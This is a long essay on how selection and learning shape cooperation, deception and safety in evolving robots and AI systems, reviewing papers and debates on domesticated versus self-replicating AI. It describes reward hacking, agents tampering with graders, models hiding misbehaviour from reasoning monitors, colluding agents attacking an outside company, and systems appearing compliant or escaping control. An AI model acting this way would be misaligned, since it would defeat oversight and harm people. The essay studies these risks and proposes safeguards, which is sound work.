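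Competition within groups makes cooperative robots harder to breed. In the models in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), stronger selection within groups lowered cooperation, and more variation between groups raised it. The groups in these models also play against each other, and cooperation loses both within and between groups unless location limits who meets whom. A robot breeder would therefore do better to score groups on the quality of their work than on whether they beat other groups.

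### Can breeders rely on reciprocity?

Robots from different manufacturers will not share a genome, and no single breeder will select them as a group. They might still cooperate through reciprocity, if each robot helped those that had helped it. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016) tested whether reciprocity would evolve. Two simulated robots foraged together, and each occasionally got stuck. A stuck robot eventually came free by itself, but it came free five times faster if its partner moved close and stayed there, which left the partner less time to forage.

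After 500 generations, clones helped each other about four times as often as they would have by chance, while unrelated robots did so only about a seventh as often as by chance. The experimenters measured chance by making the stuck partner invisible, so the unrelated robots that could see it were actively avoiding it. Collisions are bad for robots because it is hard to separate from something that can't move.

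These robots had no memory of how their partners had behaved. André and Nolfi then gave each robot an input for how often its partner had freed it when it was stuck, and ran ten more populations of unrelated robots for 2,000 generations. The robots still rarely helped, and a partner's record did not affect how often they helped.

The experimenters then bred reciprocity deliberately. They raised a robot's fitness if it helped when the memory input was high and lowered it if it helped when the input was low. After 1,500 generations they had a robot that foraged well and helped only partners with a good record. When they added about one such robot per generation to ordinary evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs, and the robots helped each other fairly often.

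Reciprocity could survive, but it didn't evolve unaided. The closest reciprocal genome that André and Nolfi could breed differed from a selfish one at 15 places in the network. Robots with intermediate genomes did badly. Some attended so closely to their partners that they neglected to eat, and others bumped into their partners and got stuck. Reciprocity helps a robot only when enough others reciprocate, so selection didn't favor improvements to these clumsy early versions.

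People selected for a useful habit that natural competition had failed to produce, and competition then maintained it. This is some of the best evidence for deliberate breeding, and a reason for designers not to wait for reciprocity to appear among competing robots. The language models that learned to return favours in Trust-and-Split also needed a training method designed for that purpose.

Unconditional helping was less durable. When the experimenters started with robots that helped everyone and then let them evolve in unrelated pairs, helping quickly declined. A breeder who creates helpful robots and then lets them compete on individual scores should expect the same decline.

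### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich extend the comparison with dogs to AI systems in general. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, which for AI means deciding which systems to develop, approve and release. When they wrote, in the time of GPT-4, people made those decisions. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness because it has no foresight and favours any trait that helps a creature survive and reproduce. A breeder can plan ahead and select for other traits, so a dog that bites may leave no offspring however good it is at getting food.

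The argument is only that selfishness isn't the default when people do the selecting, and that the outcome depends on what those people want. It doesn't follow that domesticated systems are safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

The Lausanne experiments also suggest that controlling reproduction prevents a harm only if the breeder notices it and counts it against the robots responsible. The experimenters chose every parent, so the robots were fully domesticated by this definition, yet in one treatment they still evolved to hide food. An attentive breeder could have prevented this, since the lamps took dozens of generations to go dark.

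### Competition between developers

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that breeders will be free to choose what they breed. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy those that succeed. Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, by which he means those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

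His main reason is that a system with fewer ethical constraints has more options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The agents behave alike most of the time, but the second does better whenever it can profit from an offence that nobody will detect. Competitors then copy it or lose business. A developer who selects for honesty may therefore produce honest systems and still lose the market to somebody else's.

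Hendrycks sees little difference between artificial and natural selection in industry, because people "in control" often choose whatever keeps them competitive. He adds that human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because some people behave well only when they might be caught. He expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another over people. His paper states Hamilton's condition for altruism backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness instead of less, but the correct version also gives AI systems no reason to favour people.

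Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's three conditions for natural selection are too weak to support his conclusion that AI will tend to be selfish. Dog breeding meets all three, yet it has produced friendly animals such as spaniels. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then basing his prediction on what blind selection does in the wild.

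They argue that competition favours whatever customers and regulators reward. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected commercial pressure to erode its standards.

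These examples show that competition doesn't always reward recklessness, but they involve harms that are hard to hide. People hear about a plane crash, whereas someone taken in by a false sales pitch, like El and Zou's simulated readers, may never find out. A market can select for safety only as far as customers or regulators can see the harm.

The disagreement is partly about quantities. Suppose selfish systems produce s more copies per generation than honest ones, as a fraction, and people detect and remove a fraction d of them. Selfishness spreads if

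(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1.

To stop selfish systems from spreading, people have to remove just under 5% of them in each generation if their advantage is 5%, and a third if it is 50%. Hendrycks expects the advantage to be large and detection to get harder as systems become more capable. Boudry and Friederich expect customers, testing and regulation to keep the advantage small or reverse it. Neither paper measures the advantage or the share removed for any real AI system.

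Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that breeders didn't understand inheritance either and still produced what they wanted, with occasional failures such as poisonous potatoes. The comparison is partly fair, but testing can reveal a poisonous potato more reliably than a dangerous AI, which may behave differently during a test.

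A capable AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness until after release. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish before it would hide selfish aims, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply about systems that scheme, but selection can also favour concealment in systems that have no aims, as it did in the Lausanne robots. If developers keep whatever passes a test, they may get systems that do well only on the test. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions during official inspections and let them rise on the road.

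Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become as selfish as Hendrycks fears if breeders lost all control and the systems copied themselves and competed for computing power and money. They compare such systems to domestic animals that have gone feral, and say that people must keep control of which systems reproduce.

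## Whether selection and learning escape the safeguards

Boudry and Friederich advise controlling which systems reproduce, but this only helps if the control keeps working as the systems change. A safeguard that works on this year's robots also has to work on their descendants, and the robots that leave the most descendants are those that did best under the safeguard. Learning agents pose the same problem within a single lifetime, because training can reinforce a way around a limit.

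### Doing well on the wrong measure

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 accounts of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They think the most common surprise is probably that the score selected for something other than what the researcher wanted.

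Karl Sims, for example, tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and reached a high speed by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the timing began.

A flawed scoring rule can need more than one correction. Another researcher, Krcah, wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height of whichever block had started nearest the ground, and some scores improved almost tenfold. The new top scorers were long poles with heavy heads. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. The scores alone looked like a great success, and Krcah discovered the problem only by watching the creatures move.

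Safeguards can fail in the same way. GenProg is a program that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. In one project, the experimenters capped the processor time that a repaired program could use. GenProg produced useless programs that met the cap by sleeping forever, which used no processor time. In another project, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors. The second failure is more serious for a safety engineer because the program could delete files used to score it.

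Robots can evolve a way past a barrier even when it is outside their genome, where mutation can't remove it. In the video game NERO, players train evolving robots and can place walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's physics. A real wall doesn't have that bug, but a speed limit that relies on a camera and a computer could have a different one.

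Lehman and colleagues report that researchers could usually fix such problems once they found them. But their examples are mostly simple systems whose failures looked absurd. More capable agents can target the test itself. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Its roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

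### When inspection breeds concealment

In one story from Lehman and colleagues' collection, selection against a trait produced a population that hid it. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time, coped with harmful mutations. For this, he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

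Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. Ofria made the test inputs match those in the normal environment, which helped but didn't stop the rise. He finally stopped it by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

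Fast copying wasn't harmful in itself, but the same thing could happen with a harmful habit that helps robots reproduce. Suppose harmless robots leave 1.0 offspring each on average, while robots that endanger people leave 1.2 because they finish their work sooner. Inspectors remove every robot they see endangering people. A few robots behave dangerously only when nobody is inspecting them, and this concealment reduces their average offspring by 5%, from 1.2 to 1.14.

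If the inspectors catch and remove 10% of the concealed offenders before they reproduce, the average falls to 1.14 × 0.9, or 1.026, and the habit still spreads. If they catch 20%, the average is 0.912 and the habit dies out. The threshold is 1 − 1/1.14, or about 12%. In general, concealed harm spreads if

(1 + s)(1 − k)(1 − d) > 1,

where s is the advantage that the harm brings, k is the cost of concealing it, and d is the fraction of concealed offenders that the inspectors catch. This is the earlier condition for the spread of selfish AI systems, with the cost of concealment added.

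Catching more of the open offenders doesn't change this result. Only the catch rate among concealed offenders matters, and the inspectors can't easily measure it because they don't know how many they have missed. Removing harmless robots by mistake also raises the catch rate they need. If they wrongly remove 5% of the harmless robots, they have to catch about 17% of the concealed offenders instead of 12%.

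Reducing what robots gain by causing harm is more dependable. If dangerous robots leave 1.05 offspring instead of 1.2, concealment lowers that to 0.9975, and the habit slowly dies out even if inspectors never catch a concealed offender. A breeder who can't improve the inspection could therefore stop rewarding the last small gains in speed.

The threshold also holds only if the offenders don't get better at concealment. Suppose there are 100 offenders and the inspectors catch 20% in each generation. About 1,040 more will be born before the line dies out. If one birth in 10,000 produces a robot that the inspectors can't detect, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one will appear. Catching 50% would reduce the number of further births to about 130 and the chance to about 1.3%. It is therefore worth catching far more offenders than the threshold requires.

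AI systems can learn to hide misbehaviour even if they don't reproduce. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. The penalty depended on what the reasoning showed, so hiding the misbehaviour avoided the penalty just as well as stopping did.

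### Penalties that are too strong

Lo and Zhao's own model extends this problem to populations of people and AI systems. An "aligned" AI system spends some of its resources on serving people, while a "self-directed" one spends them all on copying itself. People can penalise systems they judge to be self-directed by limiting those systems' copying. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system: those that are self-directed, those that really comply, those that spend resources to appear compliant, and those that spend resources to replicate outside human control.

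In Lo and Zhao's example, a system that complies loses 10% of its copies, one that merely appears to comply loses 15%, and one that escapes control loses 20%. The evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. The table shows how fast each type multiplies relative to an unpenalised self-directed system.

| Penalty (share of copies lost) | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears compliant | Outside control |
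|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Truly compliant systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed systems do better when the penalty is weaker, even after losing what it takes from them. If the penalty is stronger, compliant systems lose so much to mistaken penalties that systems that only appear compliant overtake them.

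That range depends heavily on how accurate the evaluators are. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, if evaluators made mistakes only 5% of the time, compliance would win at any penalty above about 11%, however strong. If they made mistakes 30% of the time, no penalty would work. The model is harsher than the example of the inspected robots in one respect, because its evaluators never catch a system that only appears compliant. Both calculations still suggest improving detection rather than increasing punishment, as did the calculation of fines for a learning robot.

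Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when human control ends. Systems in the same lineage share software and computers, so a single failure can affect all of them at once. If people then repair mainly the systems that have helped them, being helpful improves a system's chance of being repaired, and selection can favour helpfulness without any penalties. This advantage is lost if people can't tell which systems have helped, or if the systems can repair themselves. Selection may then favour no alignment at all, and the population drifts towards the least aligned type still present.

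In the model, dependence on people is also a safeguard. AI systems that need human help to recover from failures can't drive the human population to zero, because they would lose their repairers. Systems that can recover alone may keep growing while people decline. The model's numbers are illustrative, not measured from real AI, so it is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting what will happen.

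### Robots that build robots

The Lausanne robots could evolve new controllers, but people designed and built their bodies. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) considers what would happen if robots also produced offspring with new bodies. Engineers would then design the system that designs the robots, and would have much less influence over the robots themselves. Eiben and colleagues think such robots could do serious harm with no more intelligence than an animal, especially if they worked together in large numbers, as ants and wasps do.

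They describe three risks. Multiplication is uncontrolled population growth that uses up space, energy or raw materials. Maladaptation is behaviour that helps a robot with its task but harms people, such as dismantling houses for the stones or cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Domination could occur if robots became better than people at understanding and anticipating events. They might then run people's lives, as parents do for a child, and reduce human freedom without physically hurting anyone.

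Their main safeguard is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility, where people can count them, limit how many are built each day, test each one before releasing it, and shut down production if necessary. A daily limit prevents exponential growth. If ten robots and all their offspring each built one copy a month, there would be about 41,000 robots after a year and 168 million after two. A facility limited to ten robots a day would build 7,300 in two years.

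Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely that robots would find another way to reproduce, but as an extra precaution they suggest controlling the supply of an ingredient that every new robot needs. The facility's tests are probably a weaker point. Ofria's organisms also had to pass a test before they could reproduce, and they evolved to pass it without losing the trait it was meant to detect.

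A second safeguard is to predict where evolution is heading and intervene early. Eiben and colleagues admit that nobody can yet predict how a population of real robots will evolve, but they point out that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. Forecasts of robot evolution would rely on detailed records of what the robots sense and do. If robots evolved to stop sharing this information, the forecasts would get worse, so Eiben and colleagues propose a compulsory data recorder in every robot, like the one in an aircraft.

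The third is value loading, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine goals that are safe for people. A robot might, for instance, have no desire to reproduce outside the facility. But if the genome encodes that value, mutation can damage it. Suppose the value takes up 20 bits of a 240-bit genome like those in Lausanne, where each bit had a 1% chance of mutating. The chance that all 20 bits survive unchanged is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, after one generation and 13% after ten. Some mutations would do no harm, and selection could remove others, but only if somebody tested for the value in every generation. Eiben and colleagues therefore want each new robot screened before it leaves the facility.

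People are part of these safeguards, and robots could evolve features that influence those people. Eiben and colleagues suggest that big eyes or appealing sounds might lead someone to give a robot extra energy, let it reproduce, or hesitate to switch it off. The robots would not need to understand human feelings, because those that people happened to like would leave more offspring. People might also believe that an evolving population of robots is a form of life that deserves protection, which would make it harder to justify shutting down the facility.

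By 2021, physical robot reproduction had advanced far less than these scenarios require. The GOLEM project of 2000 evolved robots in simulation, then built the results. In 2005, a modular machine assembled a copy of itself, but the copy was identical, so nothing could evolve. In 2015, researchers in Cambridge used a partly automated process to build successive generations of real robots from genomes, one robot at a time. The Robot Baby Project of 2016 produced offspring that joined their parents in the same environment but had no sensors. In 2019, the Autonomous Robot Evolution Project introduced hands-free construction of robots with sensors.

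In 2021, no 3D printer could make a complete robot with a processor, battery, sensors and motors. Building one automatically meant having robot arms combine printed parts with ready-made components from a store. As long as that remains the case, whoever stocks the store controls reproduction. Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least partly on their own to arrive by 2031. Software doesn't need batteries or motors to copy itself, so the argument about uncontrolled reproduction has become more urgent for software.

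### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

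Müller and colleagues don't find the history of animal breeding very reassuring either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of their paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers selected animals for traits that didn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. AI systems could also pass on what they learn and redesign themselves deliberately, so they might evolve much faster than animals. And any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be absolute.

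The calculation for the inspected robots suggests that control need not be perfect, since the habit died out even when inspectors caught only 20% of the concealed offenders. But inspectors would have to maintain that rate as the offenders changed, and bacteria show how hard that can be. Perfect control is unrealistic, and a breeder who treats anything less as hopeless may neglect useful improvements.

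In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that today's AI is still thoroughly domesticated. One disputed example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. He adds that the many users and developers in a market are still breeders, like the thousands of farmers and dog owners who produced different crops and dogs without a central plan.

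Boudry is right that people choosing for many different reasons differs from blind selection. But people also chose the scores for Krcah's jumpers and GenProg's repairs, and still got results they didn't want. Boudry acknowledges that bad actors may breed AI systems for harmful purposes, and he attributes this harm to human intentions. That is a good reason to regulate the people who breed these systems.

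Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that cognitive ability alone doesn't create a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can run code and use the internet may be able to reach the system that evaluates it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were pursuing a test score and didn't need a desire for power to cause trouble.

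Boudry sent the journal a shorter version of this argument, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

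Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

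In *What Does AI Want?*, a further response, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. He accepts that breeders can judge AI only by its behaviour, but repeats the comparison with dog breeders, who didn't understand inheritance. He denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because their reproduction doesn't depend on whether they mislead anyone.

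That last requirement is too strict. El and Zou's models had no offspring, but a misleading habit that won votes could persist because it brought reward, and the functional definition requires nothing more. Boudry's point is stronger against the idea that such a model has a general drive to survive, since that training would not have rewarded such a drive.

The two sides disagree less about policy than their argument over precaution suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the biology, describes how domestic animals and plants sometimes return to the wild. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither wins permanently, while Müller and colleagues fear a much worse outcome. The comparison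 with computer viruses is encouraging only if AI systems that redesign themselves don't adapt much faster than the defenders.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce because nobody has made it measurable. They propose checking a system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself; whether its instructions, memories or code persist in later versions; whether it can vary them; whether something such as a reward, a benchmark or the market selects among the variants; and whether it can act on the world through a browser, cloud computers or a robot.

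For the most powerful agents, Rana and Singh would require developers to keep lineage records of every inheritable component. They also propose release conditions, including no independent acquisition of cloud computing, no unsupervised self-deployment, and an independent log of risky actions. These conditions are much easier to audit than an instruction to keep AI domesticated, but they don't detect deception directly. The Lausanne robots evolved to hide food even though they couldn't copy themselves or reach anything outside their arena. Checking these conditions shows whether a harmful habit could spread beyond its breeders' control, but someone still has to look for the habit itself.

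### Inherited and external safeguards

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the kind of safeguard and in who controls copying. Some safeguards are inherited or learned by the robot, like a value in a genome or a habit of caution, while others are external, like a barrier function that the robot can't rewrite. If people control copying, they can repair a failed safeguard in the next generation, but if they don't, the versions that get past the safeguard are the ones that multiply.

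| | People control copying | Systems copy themselves freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherited or learned safeguard** | Mutation or further training can weaken it, but breeders can test for it and restore it | It lasts only while it helps the system reproduce |
| **External safeguard** | It stays the same, but the system may find a gap that people then have to close | It restrains the original machine, but copies may run somewhere without it |

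The safety engineer therefore has a strong case for a robot whose body is made in a factory and whose speed limit is set by separate hardware. The case made by Hendrycks and by Müller and colleagues is strongest in the opposite corner of the table, where software copies itself and contains its own restraints. Most of today's AI systems fall between these extremes. People decide which systems to release, but the systems' good behaviour is largely learned, and anyone can copy and retrain an openly published model.

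An experiment could test how much the first distinction matters. Researchers could evolve two sets of robot populations under the same rule, such as a minimum distance from a dummy person, with the rule encoded in the genome in one set and enforced by a separate module in the other. They would remove any robot that failed an inspection. A second monitor would record violations continuously, but it must not affect which robots reproduce, because otherwise the robots could adapt to it as they do to the inspection.

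If both the inspectors and the monitor recorded fewer violations over the generations, selection would be making the robots safer. If the inspectors' count fell while the monitor's stayed the same, selection would be making the robots better at hiding violations. If the two counts diverged in this way only in populations with the inherited rule, that would strongly support external safeguards. If they also diverged in populations with the separate module, the module would have a weakness that robots could evolve to exploit.

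Boudry would accept deception in deployed AI systems as truly Darwinian if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations and their deceptiveness was both inherited and advantageous. The Lausanne robots came close to this, but under breeders who controlled all their reproduction. Lineage records like those Rana and Singh propose, combined with independent reports of harm, could show whether it also happens in the market. Hendrycks's prediction is coming true if versions that pass the same tests but cause more harm in use keep spreading, whereas Boudry is right if customers and regulators drive those versions out.

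Such a trend might be hard to see at first. With the 2.6% advantage in the inspection example, concealed offenders that started at 1% of a population would make up only about 1.3% of it after ten generations and half after about 180.

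## Whether robots at peace with each other are safe for people

Hardly any research on emergent competition measures harm to people, so an experiment that counted violations against a dummy person would be unusual. Every victim in the Lausanne arena and the Gathering game was another robot or program. The language models that lied to win contracts came a little closer to harming a person, but another model played the client.

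The remedies are meant to protect people. A speed limit near people and a rule against misleading patients do so directly, but breeding and most reward formulas may not. A hospital that buys robots bred to share chargers still needs to know what they will do when a nurse is standing in front of a charger.

### Why cooperation might stop at the edge of the group

A robot's relatedness to a person is 0, so the person's gain has no weight in Hamilton's rule, however large it is. Selection therefore removes any habit of helping people that puts the robots at a disadvantage, unless someone builds people's welfare into the robots' fitness.

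Relatedness could even make robots more likely to harm people. Suppose a robot can park across a corridor and hold people back while its nine companions drive through. Parking lowers the robot's own fitness by 1 unit and raises each companion's by 0.5, or 4.5 in total. If the robots are unrelated and selected individually, the behavior dies out because it lowers the fitness of the robot that parks. If they are clones, the companions' gain counts in full and outweighs the loss, so the behavior spreads. The time people spend waiting doesn't affect fitness in either case.

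Selecting whole groups has the same weakness. If the breeder keeps the colonies that deliver the most, a colony can win by working well together or by jointly pushing people aside. In the Cleanup game, the language models with a private channel maintained their own scores while the other two players' scores collapsed. People also favour their own group over other humans, even when their group includes robots. *Scammed By Robots*, by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, describes a price-guessing contest in which participants treated robots on their own team better than people on the opposing team.

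Robots can also mislead people while being honest with each other. In some of the Lausanne clone colonies, a blue light marked the poison, and the other robots generally kept away from the light. A visitor who assumed the light meant food would have gone to the poison.

Software agents have already cooperated at an outsider's expense. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate in July 2026, and about 700 of them then attacked the company Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. These agents were language models, not robots bred as clones, so the incident supports the point that agents that cooperate with each other can still harm outsiders, but not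 the point about relatedness.

Cooperation could still extend to people by accident. The Lausanne clones never had to recognise a relative, because every robot they met was one. A clone that evolved to give way to anything that moved would also give way to a nurse, if its sensors registered her the way they register another robot. But if people are around while the robots evolve, stopping for them takes time and doesn't benefit the colony. A mutation that made a robot stop only for other robots would then spread. The evolved predators lost their ability to avoid walls in a similar way, once it no longer affected their scores.

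### Putting people into the group's score

A breeder can reply that people don't need to be related to the robots, because the breeder decides what counts as fitness. The score for a colony could be

W = T − wH,

where T is the work the colony does, H is the harm it causes to people, and w is the amount of work that one unit of harm cancels out. Parking across the corridor gains the colony 3.5 units after subtracting the parked robot's loss. If it makes people wait for seven minutes in total, any w above 0.5 per minute makes it a losing habit. If the monitor notices only one minute of waiting in five, w has to be above 2.5.

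This remedy is more precise when the robots in a colony are clones, because the penalty for a bad habit then falls only on the genome responsible. In a colony of unrelated robots, a penalty for one robot's habit also falls on nine others that may not share it. The relatedness that encouraged robots to block the corridor for each other therefore also helps the breeder remove the habit.

The breeder needs people, or good substitutes, in the arena while the robots are evolving. Evolution takes so many trials that most of the people would have to be simulated. If simulated people always jump out of the way in time, H stays at zero even when a robot drives straight at them, and selection will favour robots that drive straight at people. Such a robot could hit a real patient who is on crutches and can't jump out of the way.

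Somebody also has to decide how much work each kind of harm should cancel out. That is manageable for a minute's delay, but a colony shouldn't be able to make up for a crushed hand with enough deliveries. For injuries, a fixed contact limit is a better safeguard than a large w.

The record of harm has to come from outside the colony, because a robot that reports a companion's collision lowers the colony's score and so reduces the number of copies of its own genome. Clones therefore benefit from not reporting collisions. Unrelated robots competing to become parents could gain by reporting each other, which is one of the few advantages of rivalry, and a breeder who relies on the clones' own logs could lose it.

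The reply is right in principle, since a breeder can select for the welfare of people who share no genes with the robots. It is much less certain that a breeder could measure that welfare well enough. No experiment seems to have tested either the argument or the reply yet.

### People who played against cheating robots

Several experiments have had people face a robot that competes or cheats, though the researchers usually scripted its behavior. In a 2010 study by Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati, people played rock-paper-scissors with a humanoid robot. According to *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), the robot either played fairly, claimed to have won after losing, or changed its hand gesture so that it won. People spoke more to the robot when it cheated, and most when it changed its gesture. Short and colleagues concluded that cheating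 led people to think the robot wanted to win. In 2015, Litoiu and colleagues had a robot cheat to win, lose or tie, and people were most likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win.

Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any kind of rudeness would have the same effect. They had 80 people play 30 rounds each against a small humanoid, which an experimenter controlled from outside the room. In two of the rounds it lost, the robot, depending on the group, cheated by changing its gesture to win, swore, insulted the player or, in the control group, stretched its hand. Players in the cheating group said 35% of all their words during those two rounds, compared with 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 6.5% for the stretch. Two rounds are 6.7% of 30, so players spoke no more than usual when the robot stretched its hand.

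Players also rated the cheating robot as less fair than the others, but they could see its hand change. If a robot quietly directs someone to the wrong exit, that person sees nothing to object to, so these reactions are a poor guide to how well people would notice the kind of concealment that evolved at Lausanne.

The reason for a robot's failure may affect trust as much as the failure does. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) uses a search game to separate the two. In one version, the robot sometimes picks up a red target, which takes 100 points from its human partner's team. In the other, it picks up a pink target, which takes 100 points from the team and adds 100 to the robot's own score. Before seeing the robot's result for each round, the player decides whether to add it to the team's total. The team loses the same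 amount in both versions, so any extra loss of trust over the pink targets must come from the robot's selfishness.

Khavas and colleagues published a plan for the game, without results. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), an online experiment on the same question, found that moral violations did more damage to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation worked best of the repairs the robot offered.

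### Two robots against one person

Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel studied the situation the transfer argument predicts, in which robots cooperate with each other but not with a person. Each of their 48 participants bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. Two robots that looked like desk lamps sat at the table. One robot, the "Dealer", appeared to shuffle the cards and competed against the participant. The other, the "Advisor", pressed a button to recommend a card.

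For half of the participants, the advice was right in all ten rounds. For the other half, it was right nine times and wrong in the last round, a double-or-nothing bet, so they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and made the same cheerful movement. Only one person in each group ever tested the Advisor's recommendation by choosing a different card.

In interviews afterwards, 18 of the 24 people who had received the false tip talked about the robots' intentions, and 16 of those 18 said the robots had worked together to deceive them. Nobody in the group given good advice raised the subject. Among participants who discussed robots in general, 15 of 20 were negative about them after the false tip, compared with 1 of 22 after good advice.

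The experiment can't separate the effect of apparent collusion from the effect of losing, because only the group that received the false tip lost all their winnings, and that group also saw the robots celebrate. Heimann Saadon and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the game, when people were still upset, and they acknowledge that the effect may be temporary. Still, one wrong answer and a gesture were enough to convince people that the two robots were plotting together, when a researcher was operating both from another room. A breeder who measured harm to people by counting their complaints would have to allow for such false alarms.

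Robots that get along with each other can also affect a person without deceiving her or taking anything from her. Heimann Saadon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two robots and a participant tossed a ball to each other. When the robots tossed it mostly between themselves, participants felt excluded and their well-being fell. In a follow-up, people whom the robots had excluded were more compliant with another person afterwards. In a different study, people tended to change their answers to match those of three robots that all agreed.

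### A robot that learned to beat people

*Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (Yang, Habibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that learned to compete against a person in a fencing game. The person has 20 seconds to hold a bat inside a target area in the air. She gains a point for every hundredth of a second her bat is there and loses 10 points if the robot's bat touches hers inside the area. The robot tries to keep her score low. It learned by playing against a simulated copy of itself, which took the person's part, and each side trained in turn against versions of the other. Yang and colleagues then transferred what it had learned to a real PR2, a two-armed robot that stayed in one place during the game.

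Sixteen people played 20 games each. Their peak heart rate was above their resting rate in more than 99% of the games, and most struggled to improve their scores. Fourteen found the contest entertaining, and 13 said such a robot would be desirable as an exercise partner. In a second study, ten people played against the learned controller and against one the researchers had written by hand. They found it harder to improve against the learned controller, which also seemed more intelligent to them.

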